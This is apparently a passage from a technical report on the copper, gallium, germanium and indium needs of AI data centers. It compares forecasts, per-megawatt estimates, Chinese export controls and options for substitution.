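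Much of the gap between the IEA and S&P Global forecasts comes from what they count. S&P Global expects about 28 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030. Even if all of it used 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, it would need 1.1 million tonnes, so most of the other 700,000 tonnes in S&P Global's forecast is presumably in power plants and grid lines. The remaining difference, between 1.1 million tonnes and the IEA's 512,000, comes about equally from S&P Global assuming faster construction and more copper per megawatt. Mining companies, which benefit from high forecasts, and Google supported the S&P Global study, but S&P Global says its conclusions are its own.

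Macquarie's total is lower than S&P Global's almost entirely because it assumes less copper per megawatt, just 4.2 tonnes. Its forecast has capacity growing faster than S&P Global's, from 77 gigawatts in 2023 to 334 in 2030, or about 37 gigawatts a year. The 4.2-tonne figure is hard to believe, because an Nvidia rack alone uses more than half of that, which leaves under 2 tonnes for every transformer, cable, backup system and chiller in the building. Macquarie's main reason for the low figure was the move from copper data cables to optical fiber, but S&P Global finds that this saves only 4 to 5 tonnes out of 30 to 40.

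All of these forecasts also depend on companies building what they have announced. The 2026 column *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* warns of a gap between announced and delivered computing capacity, which would reduce copper demand however much copper each megawatt requires.

### Where the per-megawatt figures come from

The figure of 27 tonnes comes from a single data center, which Microsoft opened in Chicago in 2009. According to the blog post *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center* (2010), construction took 2,400 US tons (2,177 tonnes) of copper. Fastmarkets gives the same amount as 27 tonnes per megawatt of "applied power," which implies a site of about 81 megawatts. But Microsoft listed the building's critical power, the supply for the computers themselves, as 60 megawatts, with only 30 in the first phase. That gives 36 tonnes per megawatt for the full building,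 or 73 for the first phase alone. The correct figure depends on whether the 2,400 tons included wiring for the second phase, and on whether the 81 megawatts included cooling.

The origin of the upper figure, 66 tonnes, is less clear. Litowitz and colleagues credit the whole range to Goldman Sachs and do not say which equipment it covers. The upper figure is probably too high for a typical data center, since it is well above S&P Global's 39 tonnes for AI training and even the 47 tonnes for Chinese sites with doubled power equipment.

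Another common range, 20 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, comes from a Copper Development Association study, and J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence used it in 2024. The association found about 400 kg of copper per rack and assumed a typical rack draws 10 to 20 kilowatts, which gives 40 tonnes per megawatt at 10 kilowatts and 20 tonnes at 20 kilowatts. The study's interviews ended in February 2023, before 120-kilowatt racks existed. If the copper per rack had stayed at 400 kg, a 120-kilowatt rack would need only 3.3 tonnes per megawatt. The true figure must be higher because such a rack needs heavier cables and more cooling, but how much higher cannot be calculated from the study's ratio. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie uses about 20 tonnes per megawatt in *Data centres, copper and the power paradox*.

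Unit errors have added to the confusion. Nvidia originally wrote that the rack busbars in a one-gigawatt data center could require half a million tons of copper, which is about 2 percent of a year's mined copper. A reader on its forum pointed out that Nvidia's own figure of 200 kg per megawatt gives 200 tonnes, 2,500 times less. A reply suggested that the author had meant half a million pounds, and the article now says 200,000 kg. The Copper Development Association puts US data center capacity at over 5 terawatts, but it almost certainly meant gigawatts, because 5 terawatts is more than the world's average electricity use.

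### One terawatt of data centers

A terawatt is a million megawatts, between six and seven times the data center capacity that S&P Global counted worldwide in 2025. A terawatt of data centers would need 27 million tonnes of copper at 27 tonnes per megawatt, and 66 million tonnes at 66. Mines produced 23.7 million tonnes in 2025, so this is 1.1 to 2.8 years of world mine output, or 1.6 years at 39 tonnes per megawatt.

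There is clearly enough copper, since even 66 million tonnes is only about 7 percent of present reserves. The difficulty is mining it fast enough. Construction spread over ten years would take 11 to 28 percent of current mine output each year, at a time when power grids and electric cars also need more copper. The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren't inside them* cites Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the whole system, including the power infrastructure, needs three to four times as much metal as the data centers alone, though a good part of that is aluminum.

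AI companies could outbid most other buyers. S&P Global gives the example of a 230-megawatt data center that costs $3 billion and contains about 10,000 tonnes of copper. At the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne, the copper costs $115 million, less than 4 percent of the total. Doubling the copper price would hardly affect the decision to build. It would matter much more to makers of air conditioners and household wiring, who would buy less copper or switch to aluminum.

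### Why mines respond slowly

Miners now have to dig more rock for each tonne of copper. In South America, the average ore grade fell from 1.3 percent in 2000 to 0.7 percent in 2024. That raised the ore needed for a tonne of copper from 77 tonnes to 143, before processing losses. Mining and processing the extra ore takes more fuel, water and electricity. Grades can fall because miners take the richest ore first and better methods make poorer ore worth mining, so the decline alone does not show that copper is running out. But new discoveries have become rarer. S&P Global counts 120 million tonnes in deposits found between 2010 and 2020, compared with 389 million in the decade before. Extensions to known deposits have made up for some of the drop in discoveries.

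A new copper mine takes 17 years on average from discovery to first production, and estimates of 15 to 20 years are common. About 12 of the 17 years go to exploration, studies and legal disputes, 2.6 to the decision to build, and 2.3 to construction. Most of the delay comes from learning what is in the ground, arranging finance and getting permission. A builder that controlled the land and could explore it quickly might open mines much faster than companies do today, but would still have to dig and process the ore.

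In its 2025 outlook for critical minerals, the IEA projected that copper supply could fall about 30 percent short of demand by 2035. Breakthrough Energy's *Global copper supplies won't keep up with demand* notes that this projection counts only supply from existing and announced projects. The industry could narrow the gap by building more projects or using less copper, and higher prices would encourage both. S&P Global projects a gap of 10 million tonnes in 2040, when it expects demand to reach 42 million. It expects data centers to account for only 1.4 million of the 14 million tonnes of demand growth, so most of the gap would remain even if nobody built another data center.

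Accidents and political disputes remove more copper from supply than data centers are likely to add to demand. S&P Global assumes that existing mines will lose 4 to 6 percent of their output to disruptions each year. At present output that is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million tonnes, about two to three times the IEA's figure for data centers in 2030. Cobre Panamá, one of the world's 15 largest copper mines, closed in November 2023 after Panama's Supreme Court struck down its contract, and was still shut at the start of 2026. In September 2025 a rush of mud killed seven workers at the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and its owner did not expect full production again until 2027.

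Copper averaged $9,500 a tonne in 2025, or about $4.30 a pound. Litowitz and colleagues put the price in early 2025 at nearly $6 a pound, but that would be over $13,000 a tonne. According to S&P Global, only about 60 percent of planned projects would earn an acceptable return at $9,500. The December price of $11,500 would make more of them worthwhile, but not quickly.

For now, electrical equipment is a tighter limit than copper. The IEA found that waiting times for transformers had nearly doubled in two to three years, and that some transformers cost 2.6 times their pre-pandemic price, adjusted for inflation. Copper prices were fairly stable over the same period, while the special steel for transformer cores doubled in price between 2021 and 2023. The agency estimates that grid connection delays threaten about a fifth of planned data center construction.

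### Aluminum conductors

Aluminum has about 61 percent of copper's conductivity by volume. To get the same resistance over the same length, an aluminum conductor needs 1 / 0.61 = 1.64 times the cross-section, which makes a round wire 28 percent thicker. But aluminum's density is 2.70 grams per cubic centimeter and copper's is 8.96. The aluminum conductor therefore weighs

1.64 × 2.70 / 8.96 = 0.49

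times as much, so half a tonne of aluminum does the work of a tonne of copper. It is also much cheaper. Buyers traditionally began to switch when copper cost 3.5 to 4 times as much per tonne as aluminum. At a ratio of 4, the metal for an aluminum conductor costs an eighth as much.

Aluminum conductors must be thicker than copper ones to carry the same current. There is usually room for this between buildings or in the large feeder cables from a transformer, but there may not be inside a crowded rack, where thick cables also obstruct airflow. For this reason, S&P Global considers copper essential within dense AI clusters. Switchgear with aluminum busbars needs bigger cabinets, and the joints need plating or special connectors to keep oxide out.

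Refining aluminum takes a lot of electricity, about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 39 million tonnes of copper in a terawatt of data centers would take about 19 million tonnes of aluminum and 270 terawatt-hours, as much electricity as the finished data centers would use in eleven days. The world makes over 70 million tonnes of aluminum a year, and the Earth's crust holds far more aluminum than copper, so aluminum is far less likely to run short.

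### Higher voltage

Power is voltage times current, so raising the voltage reduces the current needed for the same power. SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* works through the case of a 600-kilowatt rack. At 48 volts it draws

600,000 / 48 = 12,500 amperes

and at 800 volts only 750, which is 16.7 times less. If the designer keeps the same current per square millimeter of copper, the busbar can be 16.7 times thinner. Its resistance rises by that factor, but heat depends on the square of the current, so the loss still falls to a sixteenth or so.

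Nvidia plans to use 800-volt direct current in data centers from 2027. It says that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts needs up to 200 kg of copper busbar. If the busbar's mass is proportional to the current, the same rack at 800 volts needs about 14 kg. This frees limited space in the rack, but it saves less than 0.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or about half a percent of S&P Global's figure of 39 tonnes per megawatt.

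The larger saving is in the wiring between the power room and the racks, which usually carries three-phase alternating current at 415 volts. At that voltage, one megawatt requires at least 1,000,000 / (√3 × 415) = 1,391 amperes in each of three conductors. Direct current at 800 volts requires 1,250 amperes in each of two. If the copper in each conductor is proportional to its current, the total falls by 40 percent. Nvidia claims 45 percent, which is plausible because alternating current concentrates near the surface of a thick conductor and direct current does not. If this wiring contained half the copper in a data center, the saving would be close to 9 tonnes per megawatt.

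Direct current is harder to switch off safely than alternating current, which drops to zero many times a second and so helps to extinguish the arc that forms when a switch opens. Nvidia acknowledges that safety, technical standards, staff training and fault detection all need more work. It also expects that removing conversion steps will improve efficiency by up to 5 percent. In *Higher voltage, less copper*, CRU forecasts that such designs will lower the copper needed per unit of new capacity, especially after 2030, even as total demand grows strongly over the next few years. Some of the new converters use gallium nitride, so saving copper this way requires a little more gallium.

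### Optical links

Electrical signals weaken as they travel along a wire, and signals at higher data rates weaken over shorter distances. At the highest rates, a simple copper cable reaches only a few meters. Light in a glass fiber can travel hundreds of meters with little loss, so data centers increasingly use fiber between racks. S&P Global finds that this saves 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt.

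Each optical link needs a laser to turn the electrical signal into light and a detector to turn it back. Both use power and sometimes fail, while a simple copper cable needs no power and rarely breaks. Nvidia still connects the accelerators inside its 120-kilowatt racks with thousands of copper cables. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that optical links there would have added 20 kilowatts. At 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, supplying 20 kilowatts takes about 780 kg elsewhere in the building, more than twice as much as the whole rack contains. Replacing copper cables with fiber over such short distances would therefore have increased the total need for copper. Newer designs put the optical parts beside the chip and use less power, so they need less of this extra copper, but their lasers still depend on scarcer elements such as indium.

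### Combining the replacements

Together, the three changes could cut copper use from 39 tonnes per megawatt to roughly 13. Fiber would save 4.5 tonnes and higher voltage 9. If aluminum can replace half of the remaining copper, about 13 tonnes of copper is left, along with 6 tonnes of aluminum. A terawatt of data centers would then need 13 million tonnes of copper, a little over half of annual mine production. This estimate depends on two guesses, that half the copper is in wiring that higher voltage can shrink and that aluminum can replace half the rest.

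More efficient chips reduce the copper needed per unit of compute, even with the same wiring. A B200 performs nearly three times as many operations per watt as an A100, so a data center with the same amount of copper can supply nearly three times the compute.

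## Gallium, a by-product metal under export controls

Higher voltages save copper, but some of the converters that handle them contain gallium, a soft metal produced almost entirely as a by-product. Chipmakers combine it with nitrogen for power supplies and with arsenic for lasers and radio chips. The world produced only about 900 tonnes of it in 2025, 99 percent of it in Chinese refineries. Since 2023, foreign buyers have needed the Chinese government's permission to buy gallium from China.

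### Gallium nitride in power supplies

A data center converts electricity in several stages, from the grid's alternating current down to the volt or so that a chip runs on. At each stage, transistors switch the current on and off, often more than a hundred thousand times a second, while coils and capacitors smooth the result. Faster switching allows smaller coils, because each one stores energy for a shorter time. But every switch wastes some energy, since for an instant the transistor carries current and holds back voltage at once. The power lost this way is roughly

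P = ½ V I t f

where V is the voltage, I is the current, t is the time the transistor spends changing state in each cycle, and f is the number of cycles per second. At 400 volts and 10 amperes, a transistor that takes 50 nanoseconds and switches 100,000 times a second loses 10 watts. One that takes 10 nanoseconds loses 2 watts, or could switch five times as often for the same 10.

Gallium nitride transistors are fast because of the material's wide band gap, the energy that an electron needs to break free and carry current. The gap is about 3.4 electronvolts, against 1.1 for silicon. As a result, gallium nitride withstands about ten times the electric field before it breaks down, and a layer a tenth as thick can block the same voltage. In the ideal case, the resistance of a given area of that layer is proportional to

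V² / (εμE³)

where E is the breakdown field, μ measures how easily electrons move, and ε measures how the material responds to a field. Other things being equal, a tenfold increase in E cuts the resistance a thousandfold. The transistor can therefore be much smaller, which leaves less charge to move at each switch. Real devices gain much less than this, as Intal and Ebong (2026), in *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers*, point out, because contacts and packaging add resistance of their own.

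Small converters matter more as racks become more crowded. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, with another fourfold increase expected by 2027.

### Gallium arsenide in lasers and radio chips

When an electron in gallium arsenide falls back across the band gap, it readily emits near-infrared light, whereas in silicon it usually releases the energy as heat. Gallium arsenide lasers drive many of the short optical links in data centers. Electrons also move about six times as easily through gallium arsenide as through silicon, which makes it useful for amplifying high-frequency signals in phones and radar. Schnebele reports in *Gallium*, the U.S. Geological Survey's summary for 2026, that integrated circuits account for 73 percent of US gallium use, and lasers, LEDs, light detectors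 and solar cells for nearly all the rest.

The two compounds need very different amounts of gallium. A gallium nitride power transistor is usually a film about 5 micrometers thick on a silicon wafer, so a wafer 200 mm across holds less than a gram of gallium. A gallium arsenide wafer is solid gallium arsenide. At 150 mm across and about 0.7 mm thick, it holds about 30 grams of gallium, although only the top few micrometers are electrically active. A plant in New York recovers gallium from wafer-processing scrap, but nobody in the United States recovers it from discarded devices.

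### How much data centers might need

The IEA's upper estimate of data centers' gallium demand in 2030 is 10 or 11 percent of present world supply, or around 90 tonnes a year. If builders add 20 gigawatts of capacity that year, this is 4.5 kg per megawatt. At that rate, a terawatt of data centers would take 4,500 tonnes, or five years of world output, compared with 1.6 years for copper.

That is far more gallium than the power supplies could contain. Suppose a megawatt passes through 10,000 gallium nitride transistors, one for every 100 watts, each with an area of 10 square millimeters. Together they cover about three 200 mm wafers and hold 2.5 grams of gallium. Even if manufacturers lose nine tenths of the metal while growing the film, the total is 25 grams, less than a hundredth of 4.5 kg. Gallium arsenide lasers also use gallium, as do many of the magnets in fans and disk drives, but these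 seem unlikely to add several kilograms, so the true need may be much lower.

### Fifty grams in a tonne of bauxite

Gallium is not especially rare. Rock in the upper crust contains about 17 parts per million on average, more than half the concentration of copper. But copper collects in rich deposits, while gallium is scattered through the minerals of other metals, especially aluminum, its neighbor in the periodic table. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, averages 50 parts per million of gallium, only three times as much as ordinary rock.

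Refiners get gallium as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina (aluminum oxide). They dissolve the ore in hot caustic soda, let pure alumina crystallize, and reuse the liquid on the next batch. Gallium dissolves too, and most of it stays in the liquid. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026) reports that the gallium concentration rises with each pass, typically to between 30 and 80 parts per million and sometimes to 200 or 300. Extraction becomes profitable above 80 to 100 parts per million.

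The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year. At 50 grams per tonne, that ore contains

450,000,000 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 22,500 tonnes

of gallium. Refiners recovered about 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025, a small part of it from zinc ores, so at most 4 percent of the gallium in the year's bauxite reached the market. The rest ended up in waste, in the alumina, or in liquid that nobody treated. Eighteen million tonnes of average bauxite would have been enough if refiners had recovered all of its gallium.

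No refinery recovers all the gallium in its bauxite. The Payne Institute's estimates for individual refineries work out to 26 tonnes of gallium per million tonnes of alumina. World alumina production is about 145 million tonnes a year, so equipping every refinery would yield around 3,800 tonnes of gallium a year at that rate. This is four times present output and a sixth of the gallium in the bauxite, and better recovery could increase the yield. The Atalco refinery in Louisiana plans to produce up to 50 tonnes a year from a little over a million tonnes of alumina, nearly twice the Payne Institute's rate.

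Once every alumina refinery had a gallium recovery unit, alumina production would limit gallium output. At the average US import price of $580 per kilogram in 2025, the 26 grams of gallium that come with a tonne of alumina are worth $15, while the alumina sells for a few hundred dollars. Even if the gallium price quadrupled, companies would have little reason to mine more bauxite, though they would have good reason to add recovery units to refineries that had none.

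Current output is well below that limit. Schnebele puts world production capacity at about 1,700 tonnes a year, 1,600 of them in China, so Chinese plants ran at little more than half of capacity in 2025. The world's bauxite resources contain over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years of supply at today's rate. A builder who wanted more gallium would need new recovery plants or access to those now partly idle.

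### Why producers outside China closed

China's share is the result of policy. The government required its fast-growing aluminum industry to install gallium recovery equipment, and according to the Payne Institute, Chinese output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. The added supply pushed prices down until producers elsewhere stopped production. Kazakhstan stopped in 2013, Hungary in 2015, Germany in 2016, and probably Ukraine in 2022. The United States had produced none since 1987. By 2025 the main producers outside China were Japan and Russia, which together produced about 9 tonnes.

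Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a market concentration index to compare the supply chain's layers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. With each country counted as one supplier, gallium production scores close to 9,800, far above cloud computing at 1,410. Akimitsu argues that this concentration is man-made rather than geological, and the closures support that, because the ores in countries that stopped production still contain gallium.

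Across critical minerals, the IEA finds that refining projects outside the dominant country cost 20 to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Gallium's final purification is a further difficulty, because only one or two specialized companies outside China supply the equipment.

The market is also tiny. A plant that makes 40 tonnes a year would earn $23 million at the 2025 US import price, but only $11 million at the 2021 price of $277 per kilogram. If China relaxed its controls, the price could fall again before the plant had recovered its cost.

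### The Chinese export controls

In August 2023, China began requiring export licenses for gallium and for germanium, a minor metal important in optics. Traders told Fastmarkets in early 2024 that officials gave no clear standards or timetable for approval, and that few new companies seemed to be getting licenses. The rules cover gallium compounds as well as the metal. AXT, a US wafer company that does all its manufacturing in China, needed licenses before it could resume shipping gallium arsenide and germanium wafers to some customers. In September 2024, China extended licensing to antimony, which is used mainly in flame retardants, lead batteries and ammunition.

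China made its rules for American buyers much stricter in December 2024, a day after the US government restricted exports to 140 more Chinese entities. (The Payne Institute links those US restrictions to the 2023 licensing rules.) China's new notice banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the US military or for military purposes. China would also "in principle" no longer permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to any buyer in the United States, and would check graphite shipments more strictly.

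In November 2025, shortly after presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, China suspended the second clause for one year. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it until January 27, 2027. The military ban remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

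Ordinary licensing also continues, so an American company can apply for gallium but may not get it. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who noted that the new expiry date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on January 10.

### What happened to trade, prices and users

Chinese customs data show no shipments of gallium metal to the United States since June 2023, despite the suspension of the ban. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese authorities approved a shipment of less than a tonne around the time of the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. US companies use about 19 tonnes a year.

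China also stopped gallium exports to Japan for four months in early 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan and security. Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, found that Japan received 6 tonnes in May and was the only country to receive Chinese gallium exports that month. China's total exports had fallen from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to 3 kg in April 2026.

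Chinese producers had metal to sell throughout. Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026) shows their output up 2.8 percent on a year earlier and their stocks up 65 percent within the month. Outside China, gallium had become scarce. The IEA found that European prices were around five times as high as Chinese prices in 2026. This gap is strong evidence that the controls caused the shortage. In February 2024, Fastmarkets assessed ordinary gallium in Rotterdam at $500 to $550 per kilogram. By May 2026, according to SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026), European buyers were paying about $2,350 per kilogram for high-purity metal. Because the grades differ, these two prices do not give an exact rate of increase.

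American users found other suppliers. Their reported gallium consumption was 17.8 tonnes in 2023, 18.7 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, even though the ban was in force until November of that year. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes. Much of it came from Canada and Japan, which mostly sell gallium recovered from scrap.

Those figures exclude the gallium in imported wafers, which is a larger flow. Gallium arsenide is 48 percent gallium by mass, so the 110 tonnes of wafers the United States imported in 2025 contained about 53 tonnes of gallium. Wafer imports were 424 tonnes in 2022. Most of the drop came in 2023, when export licensing was in force for only five months, so the controls can't explain all of it.

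The high price matters little to data center builders. Even at the IEA's 4.5 kg per megawatt and $2,350 per kilogram, gallium would cost under $11,000 per megawatt, less than 0.1% of the cost of building an AI data center. Akimitsu likewise argues that the danger in the supply chain generally is losing an input altogether, rather than paying more for it. A company that feared this could easily store gallium, since 90 tonnes, the IEA's estimate for all the data centers of 2030, would fill only about 15 cubic meters. US consumers reported stocks of 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks.

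### New plants

According to the Payne Institute, companies have announced 180 tonnes of new yearly gallium capacity in five countries outside China. That is twice the IEA's estimate of demand from data centers, but little of the capacity exists yet.

| Country | Planned output per year | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60 t | Old plant at Stade, idle since 2016; restart announced in 2021 but not achieved |
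| Australia | 55 t | Target for 2028; investment decision had been due by the end of 2025 |
| Canada | 40 t | First gallium extracted in a trial in May 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | 15 t | Announced |
| India | 10 t | Announced |

These projects are at an early stage. SMM's *Rio Tinto extracts first primary gallium at Quebec alumina refinery* places the Canadian trial's extraction at the refinery, but the Payne Institute places it at a partner's research laboratory in New York State. The US government is also funding research and a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Schnebele's figures for 2025 show no commercial output from any of the new projects.

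Governments could still end the dependence on Chinese gallium fairly cheaply, because the quantities are small. The Payne Institute calculates that existing alumina refineries in Canada, Germany and the United States could yield 97 tonnes a year, more than ten times what all producers outside China made in 2025. It recommends grants, cheap loans and guaranteed prices, since new plants would otherwise have to compete with Chinese ones that cost less to run.

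### Replacing gallium, use by use

Gallium is easier to replace in some uses than in others. The table combines Schnebele's list of substitutes with Intal and Ebong's comparison of power transistors.

| Job | Possible replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Power conversion at moderate speed | Silicon | Bulkier converters, more heat |
| Power conversion at high voltage | Silicon carbide | Usually slower switching |
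| Phone amplifiers | Silicon, silicon-germanium | Suitable only for some designs |
| Infrared lasers | Indium phosphide | Only some wavelengths, and it needs indium |
| Many military radio and radar chips | None that works well | |

Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium in many defense applications, where gallium arsenide and gallium nitride circuits do things that silicon can't. This explains much of the political concern about gallium. Data centers need lasers rather than radar, and replacing the gallium in lasers shifts the dependence to indium, another by-product metal. Using silicon-germanium in amplifiers similarly shifts it to germanium, although a thin film uses very little of the metal.

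Gallium is easiest to replace in power supplies. Data centers ran on silicon converters for decades, and Intal and Ebong say silicon is still highly competitive where space and switching speed matter less. Commercial gallium nitride transistors mostly work between 100 and 650 volts. Silicon carbide transistors are already common at 1,200 volts and above, which suits the new 800-volt systems, and silicon carbide conducts heat better than gallium nitride. Silicon and silicon carbide both consist of common elements.

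Replacing gallium nitride with silicon would take some engineering. Even gallium nitride transistors from two suppliers with the same nominal ratings can differ enough to require new control circuits, protection and cooling, and a different material requires more extensive redesign. After that, the main drawback would be wasted electricity. If power passes through four stages that are each 98 percent efficient, about 92.2 percent of it reaches the chips. If silicon lowered the efficiency of each stage to 97 percent, 88.5 percent would reach them. A data center with a fixed supply of power would then have about 4 percent less compute, but its power supplies would need no gallium.

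## Germanium and indium in optical links

The optical links between AI accelerators depend on two more by-product metals: indium in most of the lasers and germanium in the core of nearly all glass fiber. A link needs only milligrams of either. In 2026, data center builders ran short of indium phosphide, the compound used in the lasers. The shortage was of wafers and laser factories, while indium itself stayed cheap.

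### Why clusters use light

To train a large model, thousands of accelerators each do part of a calculation, exchange results, and start on the next part. An accelerator does no useful work while it waits for data, so operators give each one a connection that carries hundreds of billions of bits per second. A large cluster can fill several halls, so connections between racks are generally too long for copper cables and use fiber.

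A transceiver at each end of the fiber turns electrical signals into light and back again. It is a module about as long as a finger, and it splits the data into several lanes. According to *磷化铟，再发预警*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, modules that carry 800 gigabits per second usually have four lanes and 1,600-gigabit modules have eight, with a laser and detector for each lane. But many 800-gigabit modules have eight slower lanes, so moving to 1,600-gigabit modules does not always double the number of lasers.

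### Following the light

Because silicon emits light so poorly, even "silicon photonics" chips, which guide and switch light in silicon, need an indium phosphide laser to supply it, as Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (2026) explains. A semiconductor with a band gap of E electronvolts emits light at a wavelength of about

1,240 / E nanometers

Indium phosphide has a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts, which corresponds to light at 925 nanometers. Glass fiber loses less light at longer wavelengths, with losses per kilometer of over 40 percent at 850 nanometers, about 8 percent at 1,310 and under 5 percent at 1,550. Laser makers therefore grow thin layers of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus on an indium phosphide wafer and adjust the mixture until it emits at 1,310 or 1,550. The layers grow with few defects because their atomic spacing matches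 the wafer's. Only the top few micrometers produce light, but the wafer beneath has to be indium phosphide.

The light then enters a fiber of silica glass 125 micrometers wide, with a core about 9 micrometers across. Germanium dioxide in the core raises its refractive index (the factor by which a material slows light) from about 1.447 to 1.452. Light that meets the edge of the core at a shallow enough angle reflects back inside. The steepest angle to the fiber's axis at which this works is given by

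cos θ = n(cladding) / n(core)

where the cladding is the glass around the core. With these figures, θ is a little under 5 degrees. Germanium dioxide suits this job because it forms a glass much as silica does and is transparent to infrared light.

At the far end, a detector absorbs the light and releases electrons. Its material needs a band gap smaller than the energy of the incoming photons, which is 0.95 electronvolts at 1,310 nanometers. Silicon's gap is 1.1 electronvolts, so the light passes through it. Germanium (0.66) and indium gallium arsenide (about 0.75) work. Manufacturers can grow a germanium detector directly on a silicon chip, and one measuring 10 by 20 by 0.5 micrometers weighs about half a nanogram.

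### Where the two metals come from

*Indium*, Crangle's 2026 summary for the U.S. Geological Survey, puts world refinery output in 2025 at about 1,100 tonnes. China produced 760 tonnes, South Korea 180, Japan 65 and Canada 40. World refining capacity is about 1,700 tonnes. Refiners recover nearly all indium from zinc ores, which contain up to 100 parts per million of the metal.

Germanium output is much less certain. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026), the Survey's matching summary, names China as the leading producer but gives no world total because most producers don't report their output. *Germanium* (2023), by the French minerals observatory OFREMI, gives 142 tonnes refined in 2021, 93 percent of it in China. S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026) estimates 2025 demand at 343 tonnes, with recycling supplying about 39. Either refiners roughly doubled their output in four years, or at least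 one of the estimates is badly wrong.

| | Indium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| World quantity, 2025 | About 1,100 t refined | About 343 t of demand |
| China's share of new metal | 69% | About 91% |
| Average price, 2025 | $350–390 per kg | $4,100 per kg |
| Source | Zinc ores | Zinc ores (75%), coal (25%) |
| Largest use | Display coatings | Optical fiber |

Zinc smelters dissolve their ore in acid and recover the zinc with an electric current. Germanium interferes with that step, so they remove it first, leaving it in a residue that a refinery can treat. Some brown coals also contain germanium, which evaporates as the coal burns and collects in the ash. Refiners recover only about 3 percent of the available germanium, according to OFREMI, which cites a 2014 estimate of 119,000 tonnes of easily recoverable germanium, 112,000 of them in coal. That would last almost 350 years at S&P Global's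 figure for annual demand.

Both metals are under Chinese export controls like those on gallium, but the price of germanium has risen far more than that of indium. Tolcin reports that China exported 7.5 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36.7 tonnes in the same months of 2023. The European price of germanium rose from $3,150 per kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October. Asian Metal's *Germanium Industry Annual Report 2025* shows that Chinese germanium output rose 9 percent over the year and producers' stocks doubled. Chinese indium exports also fell, by 72 percent between September 2024 and September 2025, but the US price was only 5 to 11 percent higher for the year, according to Crangle's figures.

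New germanium refineries would be profitable at much less than the 2025 price. S&P Global calculates that the plants planned outside China and Russia need $2,100 to $2,300 per kilogram to recover their costs. Projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States could raise capacity outside China from 31 to 126 tonnes by 2030, about half of what users outside China will need.

### Grams per transceiver and per kilometer

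Suppose a laser chip measures 0.3 by 0.6 millimeters, its detector measures 0.3 by 0.3, and both are 0.1 millimeters thick. Indium phosphide weighs 4.81 grams per cubic centimeter and is 79 percent indium, so the two chips in each lane would contain about 0.1 milligrams of indium. An eight-lane transceiver would contain about 0.8 milligrams.

Manufacturers use more than that, because the wafer starts out about 0.6 millimeters thick and they grind most of it away. They also lose material at the edges and in sawing, and many chips fail. If a fifth of the wafer's area ends up in working chips, each transceiver takes about 25 milligrams of indium.

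The fiber estimate starts from the core, which is 9 micrometers wide and contains 0.14 grams of glass per kilometer. *Germanium*, an older Geological Survey profile (Butterman and Jorgenson, 2005), puts germanium dioxide at no more than 4 percent of the glass by weight, which would be at most 4 milligrams of germanium per kilometer. The usual difference in refractive index between core and cladding requires closer to 6 percent, or 6 milligrams of germanium.

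Sales of germanium suggest a much higher figure. S&P Global estimates that fiber makers will use 142 tonnes in 2026. The world makes roughly 500 million kilometers of fiber a year, which works out to 0.28 grams per kilometer, around fifty times what the core contains. Some of the difference is waste. Fiber makers burn germanium and silicon compounds in a flame and collect the soot that becomes the glass, but much of the germanium escapes with the exhaust. Umicore, which recovers this waste, calls the loss significant in *Germanium tetrachloride*. But Butterman and Jorgenson report that one fiber maker recovered and reused 70 to 80 percent of its germanium, so waste probably cannot explain the whole gap, and S&P Global's total may be too high.

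If a cluster has a million accelerators with five eight-lane transceivers each, the transceivers form 2.5 million links, each with eight fibers in each direction. If the average link is 50 meters long, the cluster needs 2 million kilometers of fiber.

| | In the finished parts | Possible use by manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Indium per transceiver | 0.8 mg | 25 mg |
| Germanium per km of fiber | 4–6 mg | up to 0.28 g |
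| Indium per cluster | 4 kg | 125 kg |
| Germanium per cluster | 8–12 kg | up to 570 kg |

Even the larger figures are 0.01 percent of a year's indium and 0.17 percent of a year's germanium. Solder might use more indium than the lasers do, since one gram of indium-based solder per accelerator would add a tonne.

A terawatt of data centers, at 2 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling, would have 500 such clusters. They would need about 63 tonnes of indium (three weeks of world output) and at most 285 tonnes of germanium (ten months of world demand). They would also need 2.5 billion transceivers. *The Filament*, by thesynthesisai, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that yearly shipments of transceivers at 800 gigabits and above will rise from 24 million to 63 million. At 63 million a year, shipping 2.5 billion would take about forty years.

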